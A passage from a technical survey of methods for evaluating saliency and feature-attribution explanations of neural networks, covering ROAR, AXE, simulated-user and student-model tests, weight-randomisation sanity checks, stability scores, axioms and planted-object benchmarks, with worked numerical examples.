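The left side limits the accuracy that the new network can reach. The first term on the right is what the test should measure: the information in the remaining pixels beyond what the mask gives away. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image does not already contain. If every missing pixel has the same recognizable value, the image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. ROAD's fill blends missing pixels into their surroundings, which makes the mask harder to recover.

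The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This may explain why the same method ranked worst among four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best when the least relevant were removed first. A leak keeps accuracy high in both tests, which lowers a map's score in the first and raises it in the second. Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap results show the same pattern. Accuracy was 64.54% without the method's top 90% of pixels and 65.36% with only its top 10%. Ranking pixels by signed attribution could also contribute, because it puts large positive attributions at one end and large negative ones at the other.

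A mask's shape can affect a model's accuracy even without retraining. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests in which the mask covered the object exactly. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, blacking or greying out the object lowered accuracy much less than a masking method designed to hide the outline did. A rectangular mask doesn't trace the object, but it may hide parts of the picture that should stay visible, and it could itself look like a box or a crate.

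*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called Eval-X, in which the new model trains on images where each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. These random masks carry no information about the class, so the model cannot learn to associate them with it. One such model can also score every method, which saves a lot of computing. However, when a map removes one solid region, the resulting image still differs from the training images, which have scattered gaps, so some of the original problem returns.

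The second fault is that ROAR favours smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two control maps on photographs of birds. One removed random pixels and the other a random rectangle of the same area. With half the image gone, retrained accuracy was 70.99% for the pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. Neither control uses the model, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. As with ROAD's fill, isolated missing pixels are easier to reconstruct than the middle of a large hole.

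They then blurred maps from ordinary methods with a filter that had no access to the image or the model. Such a filter can't add information about the model, but it improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads each map's highest values improved it in 74. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so a better fill did not solve the problem. Some improvements were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

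Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the model. Suppose the input has two features, each an independent coin flip, and the label equals the first feature. Suppose also that the feature a map ranks highest varies at random with the model. If the test replaces the top-ranked feature with 0, the best new classifier reaches 75% accuracy, because the first feature survives half the time. If every map instead ranks the first feature highest, accuracy falls to 50%. This is a better ROAR score, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

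These results cast doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Both tended to remove whole objects, and removing any large region hurts a new network more than removing scattered pixels. One reviewer had raised this possibility in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2019), and two of the three suggested adding a coarse method such as Grad-CAM to the comparison. In Song and colleagues' experiments, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy between unblurred maps. Some smooth maps may also be more faithful, so this correlation doesn't show that the whole advantage is an artefact. A fair comparison would need a control map as smooth as the map being tested.

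Skipping the retraining can make the result depend on the model's architecture. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used a variant of ROAR to test whether large gradients mark useful pixels. Without retraining, the only residual networks that passed were those trained to resist adversarial examples, but simpler fully connected networks passed with or without that training. The paper therefore kept the retraining step.

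### AXE

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs. They designed their score, AXE, around three principles. The first, local contextualization, is that the score must not always rank the same explanation highest for different inputs. Comparing every explanation of a linear model with the model's coefficients breaks this rule. The second, model relativism, is that the score must not always rank the same explanation highest for different models, which is why they object to fixed human annotations. The third, on-manifold evaluation, is that the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs must not affect the score. Deletion tests break this rule.

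AXE measures how well the top features in an explanation predict the model's output. For each input x in a dataset:

1. Choose the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k other inputs that are closest to x on those n features alone.
3. Take a majority vote among the model's predictions for these neighbours.
4. Check whether the vote matches the model's prediction for x.

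The score is the share of inputs for which they match, so higher is better. Each input has its own top features and therefore its own neighbours. To account for the full ranking, Rawal and colleagues repeat the procedure for every n and compute the area under the resulting curve. The published algorithm does not explicitly exclude x from its own neighbours, but an implementation must. Otherwise, with k = 1, the nearest neighbour would normally be x itself, and almost any explanation would get a perfect score.

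They illustrate the idea with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts 1 when the first feature is positive and ignores the second. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) ranks the first feature on top, the point's neighbours come from the two right-hand clusters, where the model always predicts 1. If it ranks the second feature on top, they come from the two upper clusters, where the model predicts 1 for only about half the points. AXE therefore gives the correct explanation a score of about 1 and the wrong one about 0.5.

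A test that adds a little noise to each explanation's top feature gives both explanations a score of zero. The first feature's value is too far from the boundary for a small change to alter the prediction, and the second feature has no effect on it. Larger changes separate the two explanations but are more likely to produce points outside the clusters.

Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on deliberately misleading explanations, using an existing attack that builds discriminatory models whose bias LIME or SHAP fails to reveal. Such a model bases its predictions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, for real cases but not for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. The explanation therefore names a harmless "foil" feature instead.

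They applied the attack in ten set-ups, using data on credit, reoffending and local crime rates. For each set-up, they constructed explanations that ranked either the protected attribute or a foil first, and checked whether a score rated the honest explanations higher. They compared AXE with two perturbation scores, PGI and PGU. PGI is the average change in the model's output after adding noise to the most important features, and PGU is the same measure for the least important features.

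| Score | Failures in 10 set-ups |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |

In two of PGU's failures, the honest explanations tied with one of two foils. Rawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the scores' built-in bias toward methods that resemble them. The attack also exploits unrealistic inputs, so a score that uses only real inputs has an obvious advantage against it.

This is good evidence that AXE can catch this kind of deception. It is weaker evidence about how AXE performs on ordinary models, because each attacked model used a single feature on real data, which is the easiest case for AXE. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. Neither flip alone predicts the output, so with n = 1 AXE scores a faithful explanation at about 50%. With n = 2 the score can reach 100%, so the choice of n matters when features interact.

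Rawal and colleagues built AXE for tabular data and tested it only on tables. The glucose column in a table of patients means the same thing in every row, but the same pixel position might show a dog's eye in one photograph and a lawn in the next. If photographs were compared on a map's top 100 pixels, the nearest neighbours would be those with similar colours in those positions, whether or not they showed the same kind of object.

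Applying AXE to images would require features that mean the same thing across pictures, such as "snow in the background" or "pointed ears". A separate system would have to measure these features, and researchers would need a rule for converting pixel attributions into feature attributions. They would also need enough pictures to find close neighbours in each class. If the system missed a feature the classifier relied on, AXE could not give a higher score to a map that highlighted it. Scoring random maps and maps made without the classifier would help show how much of the score came from this system rather than the explanations.

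### Simulated users

A second model can also take the place of a participant in a user study. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call this approach SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They give the model the same information a participant would see, including the explanation, and train it to answer the study's question. Its accuracy on new examples shows how useful that information could be.

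Chen and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, the simulated user predicts the original model's output. In the second, it predicts whether the output will rise if a given feature increases. In the third, it uses a set of predictions and explanations to determine whether the original model's training data contained an error, namely missing ages filled in with the average. For the first task, they compared the results with an earlier user study. For the other two, they recruited 20 people for each kind of explanation.

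| Task | Information beyond the basics | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of an increase | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

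The simulated users in the first two tasks had 16 training examples. In the third, each question included 1,000 predictions. The simulated users were much more accurate than people, but the order of the explanations was the same in each task. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between simulated users may not hold for people.

LIME was best for the second task and SHAP for the third, so neither was best in general. The result for the second task makes sense because LIME fits a local slope, while SHAP reports a contribution. In the earlier three-feature model, b² contributes 2.25 points at b = −1.5 if zero is the reference value, but increasing b slightly lowers the score. SHAP can therefore correctly give b a positive attribution that wrongly suggests increasing b would raise the score.

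In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a real study of professional fraud analysts. The analysts judged whether online purchases were fraudulent, with or without explanations from LIME and two methods for decision trees. None of the explanations had improved their performance. The simulated users, each trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on 500, also showed no significant differences.

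This agreement is weak evidence, because two noisy studies will often both fail to find a difference. Martin and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power. They also compared decisions on individual transactions, measuring how well each score separated the purchases that analysts called fraudulent from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The simulated users achieved 0.675 to 0.731. The fraud model's own score did about equally well, at 0.695 to 0.734, so simulating a user added little to predictions of what the analysts would do.

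Chen and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose explanations for a user study, not to replace the study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, agrees that replacing people is not yet realistic, since cognitive biases and other factors affect human decisions. Simulations are also a problem for testing faithfulness, because the simulated user sees the explanation when it answers, and the explanation can give the answer away.

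### Student models

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) avoid this by withholding explanations during the test. They train a "student" model to imitate the model under study, the "teacher", using the teacher's predictions and explanations. The student then has to predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs. An explanation method is good if a student trained with it predicts those outputs more accurately than one trained without explanations. This automates the prediction task that Colin and colleagues gave to people.

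Training can either penalize the student when its attention weights differ from the words marked in the explanation, or teach it to predict the marked words along with the teacher's output. In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy, and each explanation marked 10% of the words.

| Explanation | Student accuracy |
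|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Random words | 92.4% |
| Words that encode the answer | 88.3% |
| LIME | 92.6% |
| Gradient times input | 92.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6% |
| Attention weights | 95.2% |

These figures are for one kind of student, trained on 2,000 reviews with the attention penalty. The third row is a control that marks the first 10% of the words if the teacher's answer is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. It would get a perfect score on some tests that give the student explanations when it answers, but here it made the student worse.

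The answer-encoding words, used as a control, did help one student, a recurrent network without attention. Trained on 4,000 reviews, it reached 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random words, 77.4% with the answer-encoding words and 77.1% with LIME. With 8,000 reviews, the gain from the answer-encoding words shrank to 0.6 points. Some students apparently benefit from learning any second task, so a method should be compared with random explanations as well as with none.

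Attention weights may have an advantage when the student learns by adjusting its own attention. But they also ranked highly for the student without attention, so this can't fully explain their high rank. Across different students and ways of learning, the average correlation between the rankings of methods was 0.52 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement). Changing settings such as the size of the student's layers had less effect, with an average correlation of 0.95. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

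The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with those from sufficiency and comprehensiveness. LIME scored best on both but was among the least helpful to student models. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME scores well because it learns from sentences with missing words, similar to those used in the tests.

They also tried the procedure on 30 people, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output on 20 reviews without them. Participants' average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. With only ten people per group, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes the automatic ranking.

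### Two duplicate features

An explanation can help the student even if it is wrong about which features the teacher uses. In film reviews, marking words such as "dreadful" and "superb" would probably help a student predict the output of any accurate classifier, even if the person marking them had never seen the classifier. The student learns which features are informative, but the teacher may use other features that carry the same information.

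To see the difference between the two, suppose there are three binary features, p, q and r, each equal to 1 half the time. p and q are always equal, and r is independent of them. The label equals p. The model computes f = p and ignores q and r, so a faithful explanation has to rank p first.

| Order of features | Drop in the original model's output when the top feature goes from 1 to 0 | ROAR accuracy without the top two | AXE with n = 1 |
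|---|---|---|---|
| p, r, q | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| q, r, p | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| q, p, r | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| r, p, q | 0 | 100% | 50% |

ROAR gives its best score, the lowest accuracy, to the third order, although the model ignores that order's top feature. The first order gets a poor score because a new model can still use q after p and r are removed. If ROAR removes only the top feature, accuracy is 100% for all four orders. The faithful attributions are (1, 0, 0), which leaves q and r tied. The order p, q, r would give an accuracy of 50%, so the score of the faithful explanation depends on how the software breaks the tie.

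AXE correctly rejects r but can't distinguish p from q, because each input has the same neighbours using either one. Tests based on student models or simulated users can't distinguish them either, because a student agrees with the teacher on every input in the dataset whether it learns to use p or q.

No score that relies only on a model's predictions for these inputs can do better. A second model, g = q, makes the same predictions as f on all of them, so any such score must rate an explanation equally for both models, even though their faithful explanations differ. The models' outputs differ only on inputs where p and q differ. The dataset contains no such inputs, and AXE's on-manifold principle excludes them. The first column of the table identifies p because it changes one feature without the other.

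In their main question about ROAR, a reviewer pointed out that it trains many new models and so does not test faithfulness to the original one. The reviewer's example was a set of handwritten digits with extra pixels in the corners that also reveal the answer. If the original model looks only at the corners, a faithful map highlights them. But a new model can still read the digit after the corners are removed, so the map may score badly.

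Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They test several levels of removal because they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last of a set of redundant features is removed. In the example above, such a drop would show that p and q are redundant, but not which of them the original model uses. If a model is known to ignore some inputs, they advise removing those inputs before retraining. That would solve the problem here, but only for someone who already knew that the model ignored q.

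The difficulty is smaller when the duplicates are imperfect. If q differs from p in 5% of inputs, AXE with n = 1 gives 100% to an explanation that ranks p first and about 95% to one that ranks q first. A student that learned to use q would also disagree with the teacher on those inputs. Researchers could make such differences easier to detect by testing students mainly on inputs where the likely explanations lead to different predictions, such as photographs of wolves without snow.

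*GANMEX* (2020) interprets ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than the features a particular model uses. Such a measure may suit someone deciding which measurements to collect, but not someone checking whether a classifier relies on snow. The distinction is especially important for images, which contain so much duplicate information that networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels in ImageNet still classified most photographs correctly.

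## Checking that a map depends on the model and is stable

Deletion, ROAR and similar scores are used to rank methods from best to worst. Researchers have also proposed tests meant only to rule out some methods. For example, if a map describes a model, replacing the model should change the map. A method that fails such a test has a fault, but many methods may pass, and the test doesn't rank those that do.

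### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests. The model randomisation test makes a map with a trained network, replaces learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. The cascading version randomises layers cumulatively from output to input, making a new map at each step. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

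The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, because the shuffling destroyed any link between images and labels. If its maps match those of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be explaining that link.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

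- the rank correlation of the attributions with their signs
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map

They tested the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The table gives the results of the cascading test.

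| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change almost at once, but the outline of the object stays visible | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fail |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided backpropagation map for this network was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

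With shuffled labels, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map also changed, but it still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten 0, so a viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

The choice of similarity measure affected these verdicts. Measured by SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

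An edge filter is a useful control because scrambling the model's weights can't change its output. Its maps can still look convincing, since the edges in a photograph of a bird trace the bird. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps most resembled an edge filter's, were also the least sensitive to the weights.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a small example to explain why a saliency map can show edges even when the network is untrained. The network has one 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the image. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are on. In a plain patch of sky, all nine are on or all nine are off, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. This happens with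 almost any filter weights, including random ones.

### Signs and blank pixels

The mixed verdict on Integrated Gradients followed a dispute. A workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that, for Integrated Gradients, the similarity arose because the analysis used absolute values and included pixels that always get an attribution of zero.

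Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and the reference is black. Integrated Gradients gives each black pixel an attribution of zero, whatever the network computes. Suppose also that the other two pixels get attributions of 0.9 and −0.1 for the trained network, and −0.1 and 0.9 for a random network.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All pixels, absolute values | 0.98 |
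| All pixels, with signs | −1 |
| The two non-black pixels, absolute values | −1 |

The two networks disagree completely about which pixels matter, but judging by the first row, their maps are almost identical. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the map values, the correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to the formula, which multiplies by each pixel's brightness. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives results with a correlation of 0.42.

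The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs. Blank pixels can't explain the whole effect, though. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a network for ordinary photographs, which contain few black pixels. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without. If the software shows absolute values, a viewer sees much the same picture for a trained network and a partly random one. Sundararajan and Taly agree that how maps are drawn needs more work.

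### When a faithful map should stay the same

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because the correct map is the same for the trained and randomised networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained network uses the digit, and a random one also responds mainly to it because the rest is blank, so faithful maps of the two networks would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where most photographs have one object in the middle.

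They therefore built tasks in which training should change the correct map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random ones.

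The evidence is a set of example maps for two methods, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't justify trusting the bone X-ray map. A map that would look the same for an untrained network may happen to be right, but it provides no evidence of what training changed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the condition may be too weak to separate the methods people want to compare.

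Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that ranked the same methods differently. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under cascading randomisation, but clearly beat all three in a deletion test that replaced patches of the photograph with blurred copies. They give several reasons to expect a faithful map to survive randomisation that starts at the output.

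The simplest reason a faithful map may change little when the upper layers are randomised is that the lower layers remain intact. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ(x) doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the network's output, whatever g is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel an attribution near zero both before and after randomisation.

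Strong signals from φ also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit, and every value in the first group is at least five times any value in the second. If the first group's contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most about 6%. So the regions that produced the strong signals will usually still dominate the map when the weights are random.

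Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. The model had changed little, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

### Why random noise scores best

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns the similarity measures. For patches A and B of two maps, SSIM contains the factor

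(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that produces random maps therefore looks maximally sensitive to the model. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random maps to calibrate their measures, and the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so replacing SSIM with one of the others doesn't remove the problem.

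This casts doubt on the gradient's good results, because gradients in deep networks behave much like noise. A noisy map may change after randomisation because the model changed or because the map would have changed anyway. Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should depend on the model's parameters, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

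### Revised randomisation tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes for the randomisation test. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the map from the randomised network, and starts the randomisation at the input layer. Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably less sensitive to the weights, but barely changed the result for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise had exaggerated the differences only slightly.

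The second repair randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attributions into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when they are spread evenly over the bins. The score is

(ξ(map after) − ξ(map before))/ξ(map before)

The idea is that a random network does nothing orderly, so its map should be less orderly too. Suppose half of a map's attributions fall in one of four bins and a quarter in each of two others. The entropy is 1.5 bits. If randomising the network spreads them evenly over all four bins, the entropy rises to 2 bits. The score is the rise divided by the original entropy, or 0.33. A control map of random numbers has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero and noise no longer gets the best score automatically.

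The score measures only how the spread of values changes, so it can miss a complete change in the map. If randomisation moves the bright area from the dog to the lawn without altering the spread, the score is zero.

On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best across all the networks and datasets. In some settings the random control still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested is somewhat sensitive to the weights, so all of them pass if any sensitivity is enough. Adebayo and colleagues had failed guided backpropagation, so whether a method passes depends on how much change is required.

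Researchers still use the original test, with precautions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank and HOG correlations after full randomisation and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and used the result only as an additional diagnostic. For its own variant of LRP, the rank correlation was about 1.00, the HOG correlation about 0.99, and SSIM 0.45 to 0.56, so the map appears unchanged by the first two measures but greatly changed by SSIM. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

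### Dead salmons and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it ran so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

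Its direct remedy is a statistical test. Researchers choose a measure T of how well an explanation fits, compute it for the trained network, and compute it again for B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high)/(B + 1)

If two of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

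The paper tried this on probes that read information from the layers of BERT, a language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

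For attribution methods, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between attributions and the actual effects of interventions. With this choice, a perfect method would fail the test, because a faithful method describes a random network just as accurately as a trained one. For example, if the intervention removes one feature at a time, an occlusion map with the same fill matches the effects exactly, so T is 1 for the trained network and every random copy, and p is 1. The test can show whether a finding depends on training, but not whether a map is faithful.

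More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation has the lowest average error. Infidelity already has this form, with questions about how the output responds to random changes, a list of attributions as the explanation, and squared error as the measure. Because researchers can ask only a finite number of questions on finitely many inputs, they should report a margin of uncertainty with the explanation.

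More data won't always narrow the choice to one explanation. The paper describes a network in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output. If researchers only test whether an explanation reproduces the output, they should report all three. They can also test whether the explanation predicts what happens when they force A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the explanation containing only B fails to predict. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation containing only A, leaving the one with both units.

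### Stability

Stability scores measure how far a map moves when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the map for input x, and r is a small distance. Lower values mean a more stable map. A related score divides the change in the map by the distance between the inputs. But the gradient of a ReLU network can jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so this ratio can grow without limit.

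The scores below are for the earlier three-feature model, f = 4·min(a, 1) + b² + 5c, at (a, b, c) = (2, 1.5, 0.2), with r = 0.1.

| Map | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) for every input | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.62 |

The constant map gets the best score, although it contains no information about the model or the input. Yeh and colleagues call the best map by this measure a "vacuous constant explanation". Dividing every attribution by ten would also improve any of the other scores tenfold, so maps should be compared on a common scale.

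Moving the input to a = 1.05 raises the gradient's score from 0.2 to about 4, because a step of 0.1 can now cross the corner at a = 1, where the slope for a jumps from 0 to 4. The map is accurate on both sides of the corner, so the jump comes from the model. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same point about classifiers, that different explanations for neighbouring inputs may only reflect a boundary that bends sharply between them.

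A model can change which features it relies on without changing its output. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature p when a third feature, s, is at least 0.5, and the value of feature q when s is lower. If p = q = 1, the output is 1 whether s is 0.49 or 0.51. At s = 0.51, removing p lowers the output to 0 and removing q has no effect. At s = 0.49, the reverse is true. A faithful map must therefore move all its credit from p to q when s drops from 0.51 to 0.49. A map that always splits credit equally between p and q is perfectly stable but wrong at both values of s.

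Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, try to allow for such cases by comparing how much the map changes with how much the input, the model's internal representation or its output changes. Comparing the map with the representation could avoid penalizing the faithful map in this example, if the representation records which feature the model has selected. Comparing it with the output would make the map look worse, because the output doesn't change at all.

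Stability scores are more informative when a map changes much more than the model's output does. Yeh and colleagues prove that the map must then have high infidelity at some nearby input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that some methods produce maps that change faster than the function they explain. Moderate smoothing can make such maps both more stable and more faithful. On handwritten digits, applying SmoothGrad to the gradient lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

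But the two scores can conflict. On ImageNet, the map that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the others. It also had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33, so a ranking by stability would have put it last. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), no explanation can be the best possible on faithfulness, stability, smoothness and simplicity at once unless the model's gradient is the same everywhere.

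### Axioms

Some conditions need no experiment, because researchers can check them from a method's formula. Three common ones are:

- conservation: the attributions add up to the output
- continuity: a tiny change in the input never makes the map jump
- implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same map

Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map with the same attribution for every pixel can satisfy all three axioms. In the three-feature model, each feature would get 7.25/3, or about 2.42. The attributions add up to f, they change smoothly because f does, and they depend only on the output. Yet the map doesn't distinguish between features. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that axioms can't establish fidelity, and that researchers have to estimate it by running the method on a particular model and dataset.

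Further axioms can exclude the uniform map. The null-player axiom, which Shapley values satisfy, gives zero to any feature the model ignores. Lundberg and Lee's three conditions leave a single map, but only after someone chooses what replaces missing features.

A useless map can still pass many of these filters at once. For example, a program could run a classifier on one fixed photograph and use the digits of the score to choose a pixel. For any other photograph, it would assign the classifier's entire output for that photograph to the chosen pixel. Scrambling the weights or shuffling the labels changes the fixed photograph's score, which almost certainly moves the pixel. A small change to the input changes the map only as much as it changes the output. The map also satisfies conservation, continuity and implementation invariance, and it breaks the null-player axiom only if the classifier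 ignores the chosen pixel. Deleting that pixel would reveal the fault, because the output would hardly change.

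## Test cases where the important features are known in advance

A map that marks one arbitrary pixel as important can pass the randomisation tests, but it would fail on an image where researchers already knew which features the model had used. Researchers therefore build known-answer tests, in which the correct map follows from how they made the data or the model, so they need no human annotation.

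Some designs control only which features generate the label, so researchers still have to check that the model learned to use them. Other designs control which features the model itself uses, which is what a faithful explanation should show. The table lists the designs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it fixes | How to check the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted object or watermark | What generated the label | Remove the planted cue, then everything else, and compare accuracy |
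| Grid of photographs from different classes | Which tile shows the class | Blank the other tiles and see whether the class score holds |
| Rendered scene | What generated the label, and also what the model uses if parts come out cleanly | Measure accuracy, then remove or change parts |
| Network with hand-set weights | What the model uses | None needed, because the designer wrote the computation |

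### Planted objects and grids

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions in scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 1,000 images for every pairing of ten objects with ten scenes, so the object does not predict the scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

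The researchers then tested what each network had learned. Removing the pasted objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey lowered the scene network's accuracy to 9.8% and raised the object network's to 93.1%. A faithful method should therefore assign more importance to a pasted dog in the object network than in the scene network, and one of BAM's scores is the size of that difference.

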